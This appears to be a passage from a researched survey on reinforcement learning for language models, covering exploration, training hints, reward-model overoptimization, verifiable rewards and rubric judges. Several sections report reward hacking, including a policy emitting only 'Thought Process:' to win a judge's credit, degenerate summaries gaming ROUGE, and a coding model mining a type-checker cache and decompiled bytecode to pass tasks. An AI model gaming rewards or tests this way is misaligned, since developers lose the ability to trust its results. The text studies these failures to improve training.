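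Kiegeland and Kreutzer also tested whether training could raise the rank of correct tokens that the model had ranked low. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, moved more of these tokens out of the lowest ranks, as did subtracting a baseline from the reward. Models that concentrated probability on fewer tokens did not reliably produce better translations.

Their results contradict the claim that the reward hardly matters but support the rest of the exploration argument. The researchers wrote that all of their methods would fail if training started from random parameters, because a random model would never sample a translation that earned any reward. Even the adapted model started at 20 BLEU, so it already produced usable German-to-English translations. Supervised fine-tuning still did better whenever human translations were available.

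### Fewer choices at each step

If the number of choices was the obstacle, a smaller vocabulary should make reinforcement learning more effective. Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues tested this in *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation* (2022), using translation into English from German, Czech, Russian and Turkish. For each language, they trained one model with a target vocabulary of 17,000 to 31,000 tokens and another with 1,000, which breaks words into smaller pieces. Reinforcement learning improved the large-vocabulary models by an average of 0.3 BLEU points and the small-vocabulary models by 1.2. In the small-vocabulary models, it also raised tokens from further down the probability ranking.

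The small-vocabulary models still finished behind in all four languages because they had started from lower scores. Some of their larger gain may reflect having more room to improve. A smaller vocabulary also splits sentences into more tokens, which offsets the smaller number of choices for each token. A vocabulary of 1,000 allows about 10^90 sentences of 30 tokens, and a vocabulary of 30,000 allows about as many sentences of 20 tokens. If the smaller vocabulary did help, it was probably because the models had fewer options at each step, not because there were fewer possible sentences.

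Yehudai and colleagues also tried to make a large vocabulary behave like a small one. A network's last layer holds a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token it can output. If two synonyms have nearly the same embedding, an update that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely. The researchers showed this effect in a simulation with ten actions, each copied 400 times to give 4,000 options. A network learned faster when the copies of each action started with identical embeddings, and faster still when training could not change those embeddings.

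For translation, they used frozen embeddings from BERT, a model pretrained on much more text. This system scored 1.5 BLEU points higher on average than ordinary reinforcement learning, but most of the improvement came from better supervised training before reinforcement learning began. The gain from reinforcement learning itself rose from about 0.2 points to 0.65.

Ramamurthy and colleagues reduced the choices in another way. Their method, NLPO, is a version of PPO that uses an older copy of the policy as a filter. At each step, the filter keeps the smallest group of tokens that together hold, say, 90% of the copy's probability, and the policy can choose only from these during training. NLPO updates the copy to match the policy at regular intervals, so the filter changes as the model learns the task.

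They tested NLPO on seven tasks. In one, GPT-2 had to continue a film review as positively as possible, and a classifier scored the result from 0 to 1. NLPO scored 0.611 and PPO 0.602, with equally fluent text. Stricter filters did worse, scoring 0.588 when they kept 50% of the probability and 0.579 when they kept 10%. Human judges generally preferred NLPO when both methods followed supervised fine-tuning. But differences this small do not suggest that vocabulary size was the main problem for a pretrained model.

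The film-review task also produced one of the more encouraging results of the period. Ramamurthy and colleagues compared two uses for a limited amount of data. One was to train a classifier on reviews labelled positive or negative and use it to provide the reward. The other was to collect positive reviews for the model to imitate. Reinforcement learning with the learned reward beat supervised training that used five times as much data, and labelling a review is also easier than writing one.

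However, GPT-2 could already continue many reviews positively. On two tasks where the untrained model did very badly, including writing a sentence that uses a given set of concepts, supervised training beat reinforcement learning alone, which taught the policy to repeat parts of its input. Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning usually worked best, and Ramamurthy and colleagues wrote that "a better initial policy leads to better RL performance downstream".

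### What a strong base model changes

The figure of 10^94 treats every token as equally likely, but a pretrained model considers some tokens far more likely than others. If the model gives each token of a particular 20-token answer a probability of 0.5, it writes that answer about once in a million attempts. At 0.82 per token, it writes the answer about 2% of the time. Better next-token prediction can therefore make a hopeless search practical, even though the number of possible texts stays the same.

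The type of reward also affects whether trial and error can find good text. Choshen and colleagues assumed that exactly one token was right at each position, since translation systems usually trained against a single human translation. A program that checks only the final answer accepts any text that reaches the correct one, however the model words its reasoning. But such a check doesn't give partial credit, as BLEU does for an imperfect translation, so a model that never reaches a correct answer learns nothing from it.

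If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k:

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 16 attempts | At least one success in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| 2% | 28% | 73% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| One in a million | 0.0016% | 0.0064% |

If 2% of answers are correct, a developer can get a usable signal by sampling more of them, but more samples hardly help if only one in a million is correct. If every question were that hard, the *DAPO* system, with its 8,192 answers per round, would produce one correct answer about every 122 rounds.

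### Choosing questions by difficulty

GRPO learns nothing from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong, because every reward then equals the group's average and every advantage is zero. PPO would soon have the same problem if every answer failed, because its value network would learn to predict zero reward, and the advantages would again be zero.

*ThinkPrior* (2026) calls these groups silent. If a question's success rate is p and the group has G answers, the chance of a useful group is

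1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

A group of eight answers includes both correct and incorrect ones 99.2% of the time when the model solves the question half the time, but only 33.7% of the time when it solves the question either 5% or 95% of the time. Very easy questions therefore waste as much computation as very hard ones. In the same analysis, a group with one correct answer has the same total squared advantage as an evenly split group, so difficulty mainly affects how often a question provides a training signal.

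*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning on language models, describes a run whose reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. The program had no bug, but the task was so far beyond the base model that every answer in every group was wrong.

The simplest precaution is to test the questions before training. *LiteResearcher* (2026), which trains a model to do research on the web, samples eight attempts at each question and keeps only the questions with between one and seven correct answers. *QUBRIC* (2026) does the same for open-ended tasks scored with a rubric, keeping those the starting model passes 20% to 50% of the time. Without the filter, its model scored 6.8 points lower on the hard prompts of ArenaHard, a benchmark of user requests. The exact range mattered much less. A range of 10% to 30% did worst, but it also left only 3,500 examples, compared with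 about 8,000.

As a model improves during training, questions that were once useful become too easy. *DAPO* therefore discards groups in which every answer gets the same reward and samples replacements. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) attributes the growing share of discarded groups to questions that the model has learned to answer every time. As *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) points out, generating the discarded answers still takes compute. With groups of 16 and a 2% success rate, it takes about 58 answers on average to get one useful group.

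Newer methods therefore try to predict which questions will be useful before sampling answers to them. *Where Groups Split* (2026) reports that such predictions improved GRPO on mathematics and logic for models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) remeasures pass@k after each round of training and moves to harder questions as the model improves.

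Silent groups do not fully explain why hard questions are slow to learn. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) studied 156 questions and found that the hard ones contributed to an average of 2.14 training steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy ones. Every question had a useful group in at least one of the five runs. Of these questions, 35 contributed at least as often as the average learnable question but still improved slowly.

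### When the model almost never succeeds

Filtering avoids wasted computation, but it also keeps the model from training on the problems it most needs to learn. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 32 attempts at each problem in a standard mathematics set. The model found a correct answer to fewer than half of the problems. It might have solved some of the others with more attempts, since a model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all 32 about half the time. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed 64,000 questions through training and also found many that the model never answered correctly, especially when the model was weak.

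Making the model's choices more random did not help it solve hard problems. Qu and colleagues rewarded higher entropy and, in another run, raised the upper clipping limit, as *DAPO* does. Entropy grew sharply in both runs, but the model solved about as few hard problems as with ordinary training. Rewarding success in any of k attempts, instead of each attempt separately, also failed. That objective can keep a model from concentrating too much on problems it already solves, but it gives no reward when every attempt fails.

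Other methods try to give credit for individual steps, but they can still fail when the model never earns the final reward. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested two of them, along with plain reinforcement learning and a method that encourages varied answers. The task was to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model never succeeded before training, and its success rate stayed at zero with all four methods. The step-by-step methods judge a step by continuing from it many times and counting how often the attempts succeed, so when every continuation fails, every step gets the same score. With any of the four methods, the model could learn to solve a smaller graph that it already solved about 20% of the time.

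The model did learn the large graph, with no change to the algorithm, when half of the training problems used an easier graph with five branches of five nodes. Other easy graphs did not work, because the easier problems had to require the same kind of search as the hard ones. With two long branches, the model learned to try two branches and then commit to an answer. With five very short ones, it learned to look up the answer without backtracking.

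Qu and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they mixed 256 hard math problems with 256 easier ones. The model solved fewer of the hard problems than when it trained on the hard ones alone. Training concentrated on problems where the model was already earning rewards. The two studies are compatible, because one general procedure solves every star graph, while a competition problem may depend on an idea the model can't learn from easier problems.

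By 2026, many developers were instead giving the model part of a solution during training. In *Off-Context GRPO* (2026), Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues measured the effect on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. Their model solved 9.1% without help and 79% with the longest solution prefix. In *POPE*, the model practises each problem both without help and with the opening of a human-written solution, which it is told to build on. Qu and colleagues report that this let it solve 10% more of the hard training problems, measured by pass@16, and that what it learned carried over to problems without hints. They did not train the model to imitate the human solution, having found that doing so either limited later gains or destabilized training.

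Hints create a mismatch, because the model practises with help that it will not have later. Agrawal and colleagues correct for this by weighting each answer by

π(answer | question alone) / π(answer | question with hint)

The correction leaves a correct answer most of its credit if the model could almost have found it unaided, but very little if the answer copies the hint. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time alone and 50% of the time with a hint, the correction on average cuts the credit for a hinted success to a fiftieth and nearly doubles the penalty for a hinted failure. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method beat ordinary GRPO by 3.9 percentage points across several mathematics benchmarks. With models of 3 and 1.5 billion parameters, hint methods without the correction did worse than GRPO without hints.

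The correction makes it harder for the model to learn from successes on the hardest problems. As its success rate without hints approaches zero, so does the credit for a success with a hint, and the model learns mainly from its failures. Uncorrected hints provide a stronger training signal, but they rely on the skill transferring to the problem without the hint.

Another approach, used in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), is to reduce hints as the model becomes more likely to solve a problem alone. In the paper's analysis, hints begin to shrink once the model is more likely than not to solve the problem unaided at least once in a group of attempts. For groups of eight, that means a success rate above 8.3% per attempt. In the paper's simulation, GRPO without hints learned the easy problems but made no progress on the hard ones.

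Baidu used fading hints on a production model with about a trillion parameters. According to the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), hard questions came with the first part of a worked chain of reasoning, and the share revealed shrank as

initial share × exp(−γ × training step × initial pass@k)

where γ sets the speed. Hints therefore disappear sooner for questions that the starting model could sometimes solve. Taken literally, the formula never withdraws the hint from a question with an initial pass@k of zero. Baidu also reduced the weight of answers to questions that the model had already mastered, which shifted training towards harder ones.

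These partial solutions are made by cutting a complete solution short. For a textbook or competition problem, a developer can usually get the complete solution from a person or a stronger model. If nobody has solved the problem, the model has to build up to it through easier problems or find its first success by sampling.

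## Where would a trustworthy reward for text come from?

A model can learn from a good answer only if that answer gets a higher reward than a bad one. In mathematics and programming, developers now get such rewards from programs that compare final answers or run tests, and training can continue much longer than it could with RLHF. Most other writing can't be checked this way. Before 2024, researchers tried formulas that measure overlap with a human-written text and models that predict human preferences. With enough training on either, scores rose but the writing got worse. Developers have since turned to written criteria and model judges, and experiments in 2026 found the same problem with these.

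### Text has no final score

A game of Go ends with a winner, and an Atari game displays a score. Irpan thought Atari suited reinforcement learning so well partly because the player's goal is to maximize that score, so nobody has to design a reward. In other tasks, the reward has to capture exactly what its designer wants. Irpan describes a boat-racing game whose reward included points for collecting power-ups that help a boat finish sooner. The trained boat collected power-ups instead of finishing the race because that earned more reward.

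A program that plays a game can be rewarded for winning, but summarizing an article has no equivalent result. A summary should be accurate, complete, readable and short, and people disagree about how much each of these matters. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) observed that open-ended writing is less tied to any notion of reward than the control problems researchers developed reinforcement learning to solve.

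### Rewarding word overlap

An early substitute was ROUGE, the standard formula for scoring summaries, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used it as the reward for a model that summarized news articles. They also took summaries of 100 articles and had five people rate each summary from 1 to 10.

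| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning on ROUGE | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

In experiments by Paulus and colleagues, reinforcement learning produced the highest ROUGE score and the least readable summaries. Its summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button scored 50.00, compared with 41.58 for the supervised model's. The higher-scoring summary began with two sound sentences, followed by fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." The human-written summary also contained the words "Lewis Hamilton has", so the fragment raised the score even though it was meaningless. When the researchers rewarded the model for matching pairs of words in the human-written summaries, its summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped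 in mid-sentence.

The remedy was to continue next-token training on human-written summaries alongside reinforcement learning. This restored readability but cut the ROUGE gain from 2.9 points to 1.6.

ROUGE also became less useful as models improved. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), it agreed with human judges on about 57% of comparisons between summaries by supervised models. For summaries by models trained on human feedback, it agreed on about 50%, no better than chance.

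### How a learned reward fails

A reward model trained on human comparisons worked much better. In the same OpenAI experiments, people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. But when the researchers weakened the KL penalty, which let policies move further from their starting point, the summaries improved at first and then got worse. Eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries that people liked less.

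Measuring this carefully with human judges would have cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then trained policies to maximize the proxy's score. They could check the gold score very cheaply at any point.

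The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the gold score well:

gold score = d × (α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and the starting policy scores zero. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors eventually reduce it. The gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals β × d. It returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), about 2.7 times as far from the start as the peak. A policy trained that far would be no better than before training, despite a much higher proxy score.

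Picking the best of n sampled answers by proxy score, with no further training, gave a similar curve with d in place of log d. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve on up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Random error in the proxy explains only part of this. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting answers with high proxy scores then raises true quality by half as much as it raises the score. For quality to fall, the proxy must become misleading as the policy moves away from the proxy's training data. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where extra length helps.

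### Why RLHF had to stop early

In these experiments, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If quality peaked after 1,000 steps, then under the fitted curve it would fall back to its starting level after about 2,700. Further training against the same reward model after the peak therefore lowered quality.

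The obvious ways to postpone the peak had limited effects. A KL penalty slowed the policy's movement away from its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was no higher than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues compared the penalty to early stopping, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and peaked at almost the same distance. Larger reward models helped, since β fell smoothly as they grew.

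More human comparisons help too, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much true quality can improve:

gain ∝ √(the smaller of K and log M)

where K is the KL divergence the developer allows and M is the number of comparisons. If K is large enough not to matter, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons can support would take about a trillion. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, although they tested ways of selecting or reweighting answers instead of full reinforcement-learning runs.

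Their proof assumes that developers choose which pairs to compare without knowing which answers are good. Collecting new comparisons on the improved policy's answers breaks that assumption and may avoid the limit. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting a run into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, would add β × d × log k to the final score. Each round would require additional human labour.

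Removing the separate reward model did not solve the problem either. Direct alignment methods train the policy directly on human comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve from Gao and colleagues also fit their results.

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, December 2024), a larger test of RLHF's scaling, appeared after OpenAI had released o1. It covered more than 20 trained models with 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. Performance improved early in training and then barely changed, even as the reward kept rising. With four answers per prompt and a 9-billion-parameter reward model, the average over five benchmarks of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge rose from 50.7 to 52.3. Even for mathematics, Hou and colleagues used a reward from a model they had trained to predict whether an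 answer was correct. They suspected that this model's errors caused the plateau, but they could not rule out the optimization method as the cause.

### "Just barely RL"

In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left the company that year, made the general argument in a post titled *RLHF is just barely RL*. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, learned from winning and losing games. Training it with RLHF would instead mean asking people which of two board positions they liked better, collecting perhaps 100,000 answers and training a network to imitate this "vibe check". The program would then learn to reach positions that the network scored highly.

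Karpathy expected this to fail for two reasons. A position that looks good to people may not lead to a win. Worse, the program would soon find positions unlike any in the training data that the network overrated. Language models did the same, sometimes answering many prompts with "The the the the the the" because the reward model scored it highly. When developers added such cases to the reward model's training data, the language model found others. They could therefore run RLHF for only a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

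Karpathy still thought RLHF was useful, partly because people find it easier to pick the best of several poems than to write a good one. He wrote that nobody had yet convincingly demonstrated real reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale, but that whoever found an objective reward might build a model that could beat people at open-ended problem solving.

OpenAI released o1-preview a month later. According to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people for the research group Epoch AI about training environments, OpenAI trained o1 on mathematics and programming problems with verifiable answers. Karpathy had asked how anyone could objectively reward summarizing an article, telling a joke or rewriting Java code in Python. Tests can largely determine whether the Python program works, but o1's release did not resolve how to reward the summary or the joke.

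### What a program can check

A program that checks whether a final answer equals the correct one, such as 77, applies the same test however far the policy has moved from its starting point. It didn't learn from examples, so unfamiliar text can't cause the kind of errors it causes in a reward model. DeepSeek chose rule-based rewards for R1-Zero for this reason.

Training runs grew between 2020 and 2025. Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter summarization model in 2020 took about 7,700 processor-hours. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports trial runs of up to 16,000 processor-hours each on an 8-billion-parameter model, using newer processors, and its largest run took about six times as many. The reward followed a curve that levels off at a ceiling, and the researchers could predict the later part of stable runs from the earlier part.

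A check can still be wrong. Rules for comparing answers often reject correct ones, such as 0.5 when the stored answer is 1/2. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that such errors became more common as the policy improved. Using a language model to recognize equivalent answers was more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but during training, policies learned to produce wrong answers that it accepted.

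Tests for computer programs can also reject correct solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* described an audit of 27.6% of a well-known set of programming problems, concentrating on those that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or 16% of the whole set, had tests that reject correct solutions.

Random errors do surprisingly little damage. If a checker reverses its verdict with probability ε, a correct answer earns 1 − ε on average and a wrong one earns ε. The difference, 1 − 2ε, favours the correct answer as long as ε is below one half. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of experiments with such errors, includes one that fits this arithmetic. Reversing the rewards for up to 40% of questions slowed learning or reduced accuracy somewhat, and at 50% the model learned nothing. A Llama model in the same experiment was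 less tolerant and collapsed at 30%.

Consistent errors are more dangerous because a policy can learn to trigger them. In another experiment in the review, a model judge credited answers merely for opening like reasoning. After training, 94% of the policy's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". Unit tests that let some wrong programs pass raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed the score on new problems by only 0.20. Even with a fixed program that checked logic, reward and real performance began to diverge after about 250 steps.

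### Passing the test without doing the task

As models became better programmers, they also found ways to avoid doing tasks as intended, even when the tests were sound. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026, describes how the company makes training problems for its programming model. An agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to write it again. The program's existing tests provide the reward.

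In one case, the model found a cache left behind by a Python type checker, worked out its file format and recovered the signature (the name and inputs) of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to reconstruct a third-party interface. The flaw in both cases was that the task's creators had left these files accessible. Better tests would not have prevented either shortcut, because the recovered information was correct. Cursor found these cases by using other AI agents to monitor the training.

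Barber and Denain's interviewees said the most important quality of a training task was resistance to this kind of gaming. They mentioned models that searched for a published solution or looked up later versions of the code, which already contained the fix. Making a grader robust takes many rounds of revision, and a task typically costs between $200 and $2,000. A trustworthy reward therefore still takes a lot of human effort, but people now spend it on building tasks instead of comparing answers.

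One of the researchers interviewed also pointed out that many programs can pass the same tests, and that some are better designed than others.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

A model can reach the right answer by guessing or through mistakes that cancel out. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training reinforces the faulty steps as well. A mathematical proof may have no final answer to compare, because the reasoning is the whole task.

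*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained one language model to find faults in proofs and used it to train a second model to write proofs. The first model could earn reward by inventing faults, so the team added a check on whether the faults it reported were real. The second model learned to find and correct mistakes in its own proofs before submitting them. As the proofs became harder to judge, the system spent more computation on checking them and used the results to improve the first model without human labels.

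The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a related method that deducts reward for unsound steps in mathematical reasoning even when the final answer is right. Both approaches make the reward depend on a model's judgement again.

### Rubrics and model judges

For medical advice or scientific explanations, developers now often use rubrics, with a language model as the judge. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a strong model write 7 to 20 criteria per question, usually with a reference answer to guide it. One version of the reward was

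reward = weight of the criteria met / weight of all criteria

Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. An answer that met an essential and an optional criterion but missed an important one would score 1.3 out of 2, or 0.65. Having the judge read the rubric and give one overall score worked somewhat better.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and tested it on 1,000 others:

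| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall impression | 23.9% |
| Judge compares with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and the two together added 12. But GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, both supplied the rewards and graded the trained models, so some of the improvement could have come from learning what it scores highly. In a separate experiment, rubric training also raised scores on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7% relative to training on the judge's overall rating. It is harder to attribute that gain to learning what the judge scores highly.

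*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested for reward hacking by having three stronger models grade the same answers as the training judge. It measured how often all three rejected a criterion that the training judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this rejection rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions during training. A typical error was to give full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

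Training with the better judge did not improve the answers overall. The three strong models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of medical questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics were the likely cause. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. People can list what a good answer should mention much more easily than they can list all the ways it could mislead. The evidence is correlational, and each setting had only one training run.

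*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured with reward models. On medical questions, a strong judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the judge used for training rose to 72%. On science questions, the strong judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. The strong judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge, which made it too expensive to grade every answer during training.

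Yang and colleagues hid a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick would always work. This raised the final score on science questions from about 46% to 53%. The peak score hardly changed, so the method mainly slowed the decline that followed. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead looks for defects in the rubrics and repairs them before training starts.

Developers can also try to detect the peak and stop training there. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy answer questions with the rubric in view, then compared how probable the policy found those answers with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities, the more the policy had learned what the rubric asks for. This measure needs no outside judge, and in all four main runs it peaked within 100 steps of the strong judges' score. With the weak judge, the measure and the strong judges' score peaked midway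 through training, while the training reward was still rising at or near the end.

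## Why did early training on checkable answers look unpromising, and what changed?

Between 2022 and early 2024, several groups trained language models on answers that a program could check. The gains were mostly small or soon levelled off, and a prominent OpenAI study favoured having people grade every step of the reasoning instead. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a model trained with almost the same reward as the earlier work. Its score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70% during training. DeepSeek had started from a much stronger base model, allowed far longer answers, used harder problems and trained for longer. The evidence is strongest that the base model mattered, while the effects of the other changes are harder to separate.

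### Learning from one's own correct answers

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters, a few worked examples, then had it write out its reasoning and an answer for each training question. They kept the attempts that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and used the improved model to generate the next set. This is a form of expert iteration, in which a model imitates its own best attempts. It is also close to a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, because wrong attempts don't contribute to the update.

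The loop stalls once the model stops solving new questions, so Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each question it had missed and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then removed the hint and fine-tuned the model on that reasoning as if it had found the solution unaided.

| Test | GPT-J shown worked examples | GPT-J fine-tuned to answer directly | STaR |
|---|---|---|---|
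| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 36.6% | 60.0% | 72.5% |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 3.1% | 5.8% | 10.7% |

The first result nearly matched a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model 30 times as large, which scored 73.0%. The GSM8K result was much less impressive. After 36 rounds, and ten more with hints, the model had correct solutions to learn from for only 28.7% of the training questions, and the hints accounted for 0.5 percentage points of that.

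Sampling more varied attempts produced more correct answers, but more of them came from faulty reasoning, and training on that reasoning hurt the model. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start the training loop even on addition. A later variant, V-STaR, also used the wrong attempts, training a second model to tell good solutions from bad. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), this improved accuracy on programming and mathematics tests by 4% to 17%.

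### Ten more programs out of 5,000

Unit tests offered another automatic reward. In *CodeRL*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a 770-million-parameter model on APPS, a set of 10,000 programming problems, half of which they kept for testing. A program earned 1 if it passed every test, −0.3 if it failed any, −0.6 if it crashed and −1 if it did not compile. The baseline was the reward for the program the model was most likely to write. A second network, the critic, learned to predict the test results and gave different tokens different shares of the credit.

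Before reinforcement learning, the model had already imitated human-written programs for up to ten epochs (passes through the training data). Le and colleagues then compared several ways to continue:

| Further training | Solved at the first attempt | Problems out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00% | 100 |
| More imitation | 1.50% | 75 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.64% | 82 |
| Both, with equal credit for every token | 1.62% | 81 |
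| Both, with the critic | 2.20% | 110 |

The best version solved 14 more interview-level problems than the starting model but four fewer introductory ones, and each solved three competition-level problems. Le and colleagues attributed the decline under reinforcement learning alone to vanishing gradients, meaning updates too weak to teach the model much.

Better pretraining roughly tripled the success rate, while reinforcement learning raised it by a tenth. Among models that had only imitated human programs, the rate rose from 0.68% to 1.30% when the model grew from 60 to 770 million parameters. It then rose to 2.00% with much more Python code and a next-token training objective.

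### Right answers and flawed reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked whether a model needed feedback on its reasoning as well as on its final answer. They trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on GSM8K and measured both the share of problems with a wrong final answer and the share of correctly answered problems in which human graders found a mistake in the reasoning.

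All their reinforcement learning used expert iteration. The simplest version kept solutions with the correct final answer, as STaR did. Other versions used a reward model to select solutions. An outcome reward model learned to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer, and a step-level reward model learned from human judgements of each step. At test time, the model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

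| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for final answers, no imitation | vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | outcome model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Reward for final answers, no imitation | outcome model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation, then step-level reward model | step-level model | 12.9% | 3.8% |
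| Imitation, then outcome reward model | outcome model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

Rewarding a model for correct final answers worked almost as well as training it to imitate written solutions, and required only one to four tokens of human input per question instead of hundreds. But the rewarded model reached a larger share of its correct answers through faulty reasoning. In one example, it wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still got the correct total of 12.

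The human graders often disagreed, so the figures for flawed reasoning are rough. The 19.8% in the table would be 7.9% if both graders had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one were enough.

Step-by-step human feedback did not clearly beat the outcome reward model, which had learned only from final answers. That model's predictions agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspected that it was easier for the model to recognize a sound step than to work out the answer. They warned that this might not hold in other fields, because in mathematics bad reasoning rarely leads to a correct result.

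Reinforcement learning also added little when a reward model chose among 96 solutions. For the model that had imitated human solutions, it cut the share of wrong answers from 14.8% to 12.7%. The gain was larger when the model gave only its single most likely answer, with the share falling from 41.1% to 31.2%. A developer who could sample many solutions therefore had little reason to do the extra training.

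### The preference for step-by-step grading

OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) started from the base version of GPT-4 and used the competition problems in MATH. Human labellers marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as good, bad or neutral. A step-level reward model trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was correct, and the product of these probabilities was the solution's score. A solution with ten steps at 95% each would score about 0.60.

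Choosing from many solutions to each of 500 test problems, the step-level model picked a correct one 78.2% of the time. An outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote. On questions from recent school science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from for each question, the step-level model was correct on 72.9%, the outcome reward model on 63.8% and the majority vote on 61.3%.

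The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They used the large step-level model in place of human labellers and applied each kind of label to the same solutions. Step-level labels still produced the better reward model. Part of the outcome model's weakness came from the answer check, which accepts a solution with the right final answer even when its reasoning is wrong.

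Lightman and colleagues provided good evidence that step labels produce a reward model that is better at evaluating finished solutions. They deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so they did not test whether the reward model would remain reliable once a policy trained against it began to exploit its errors.

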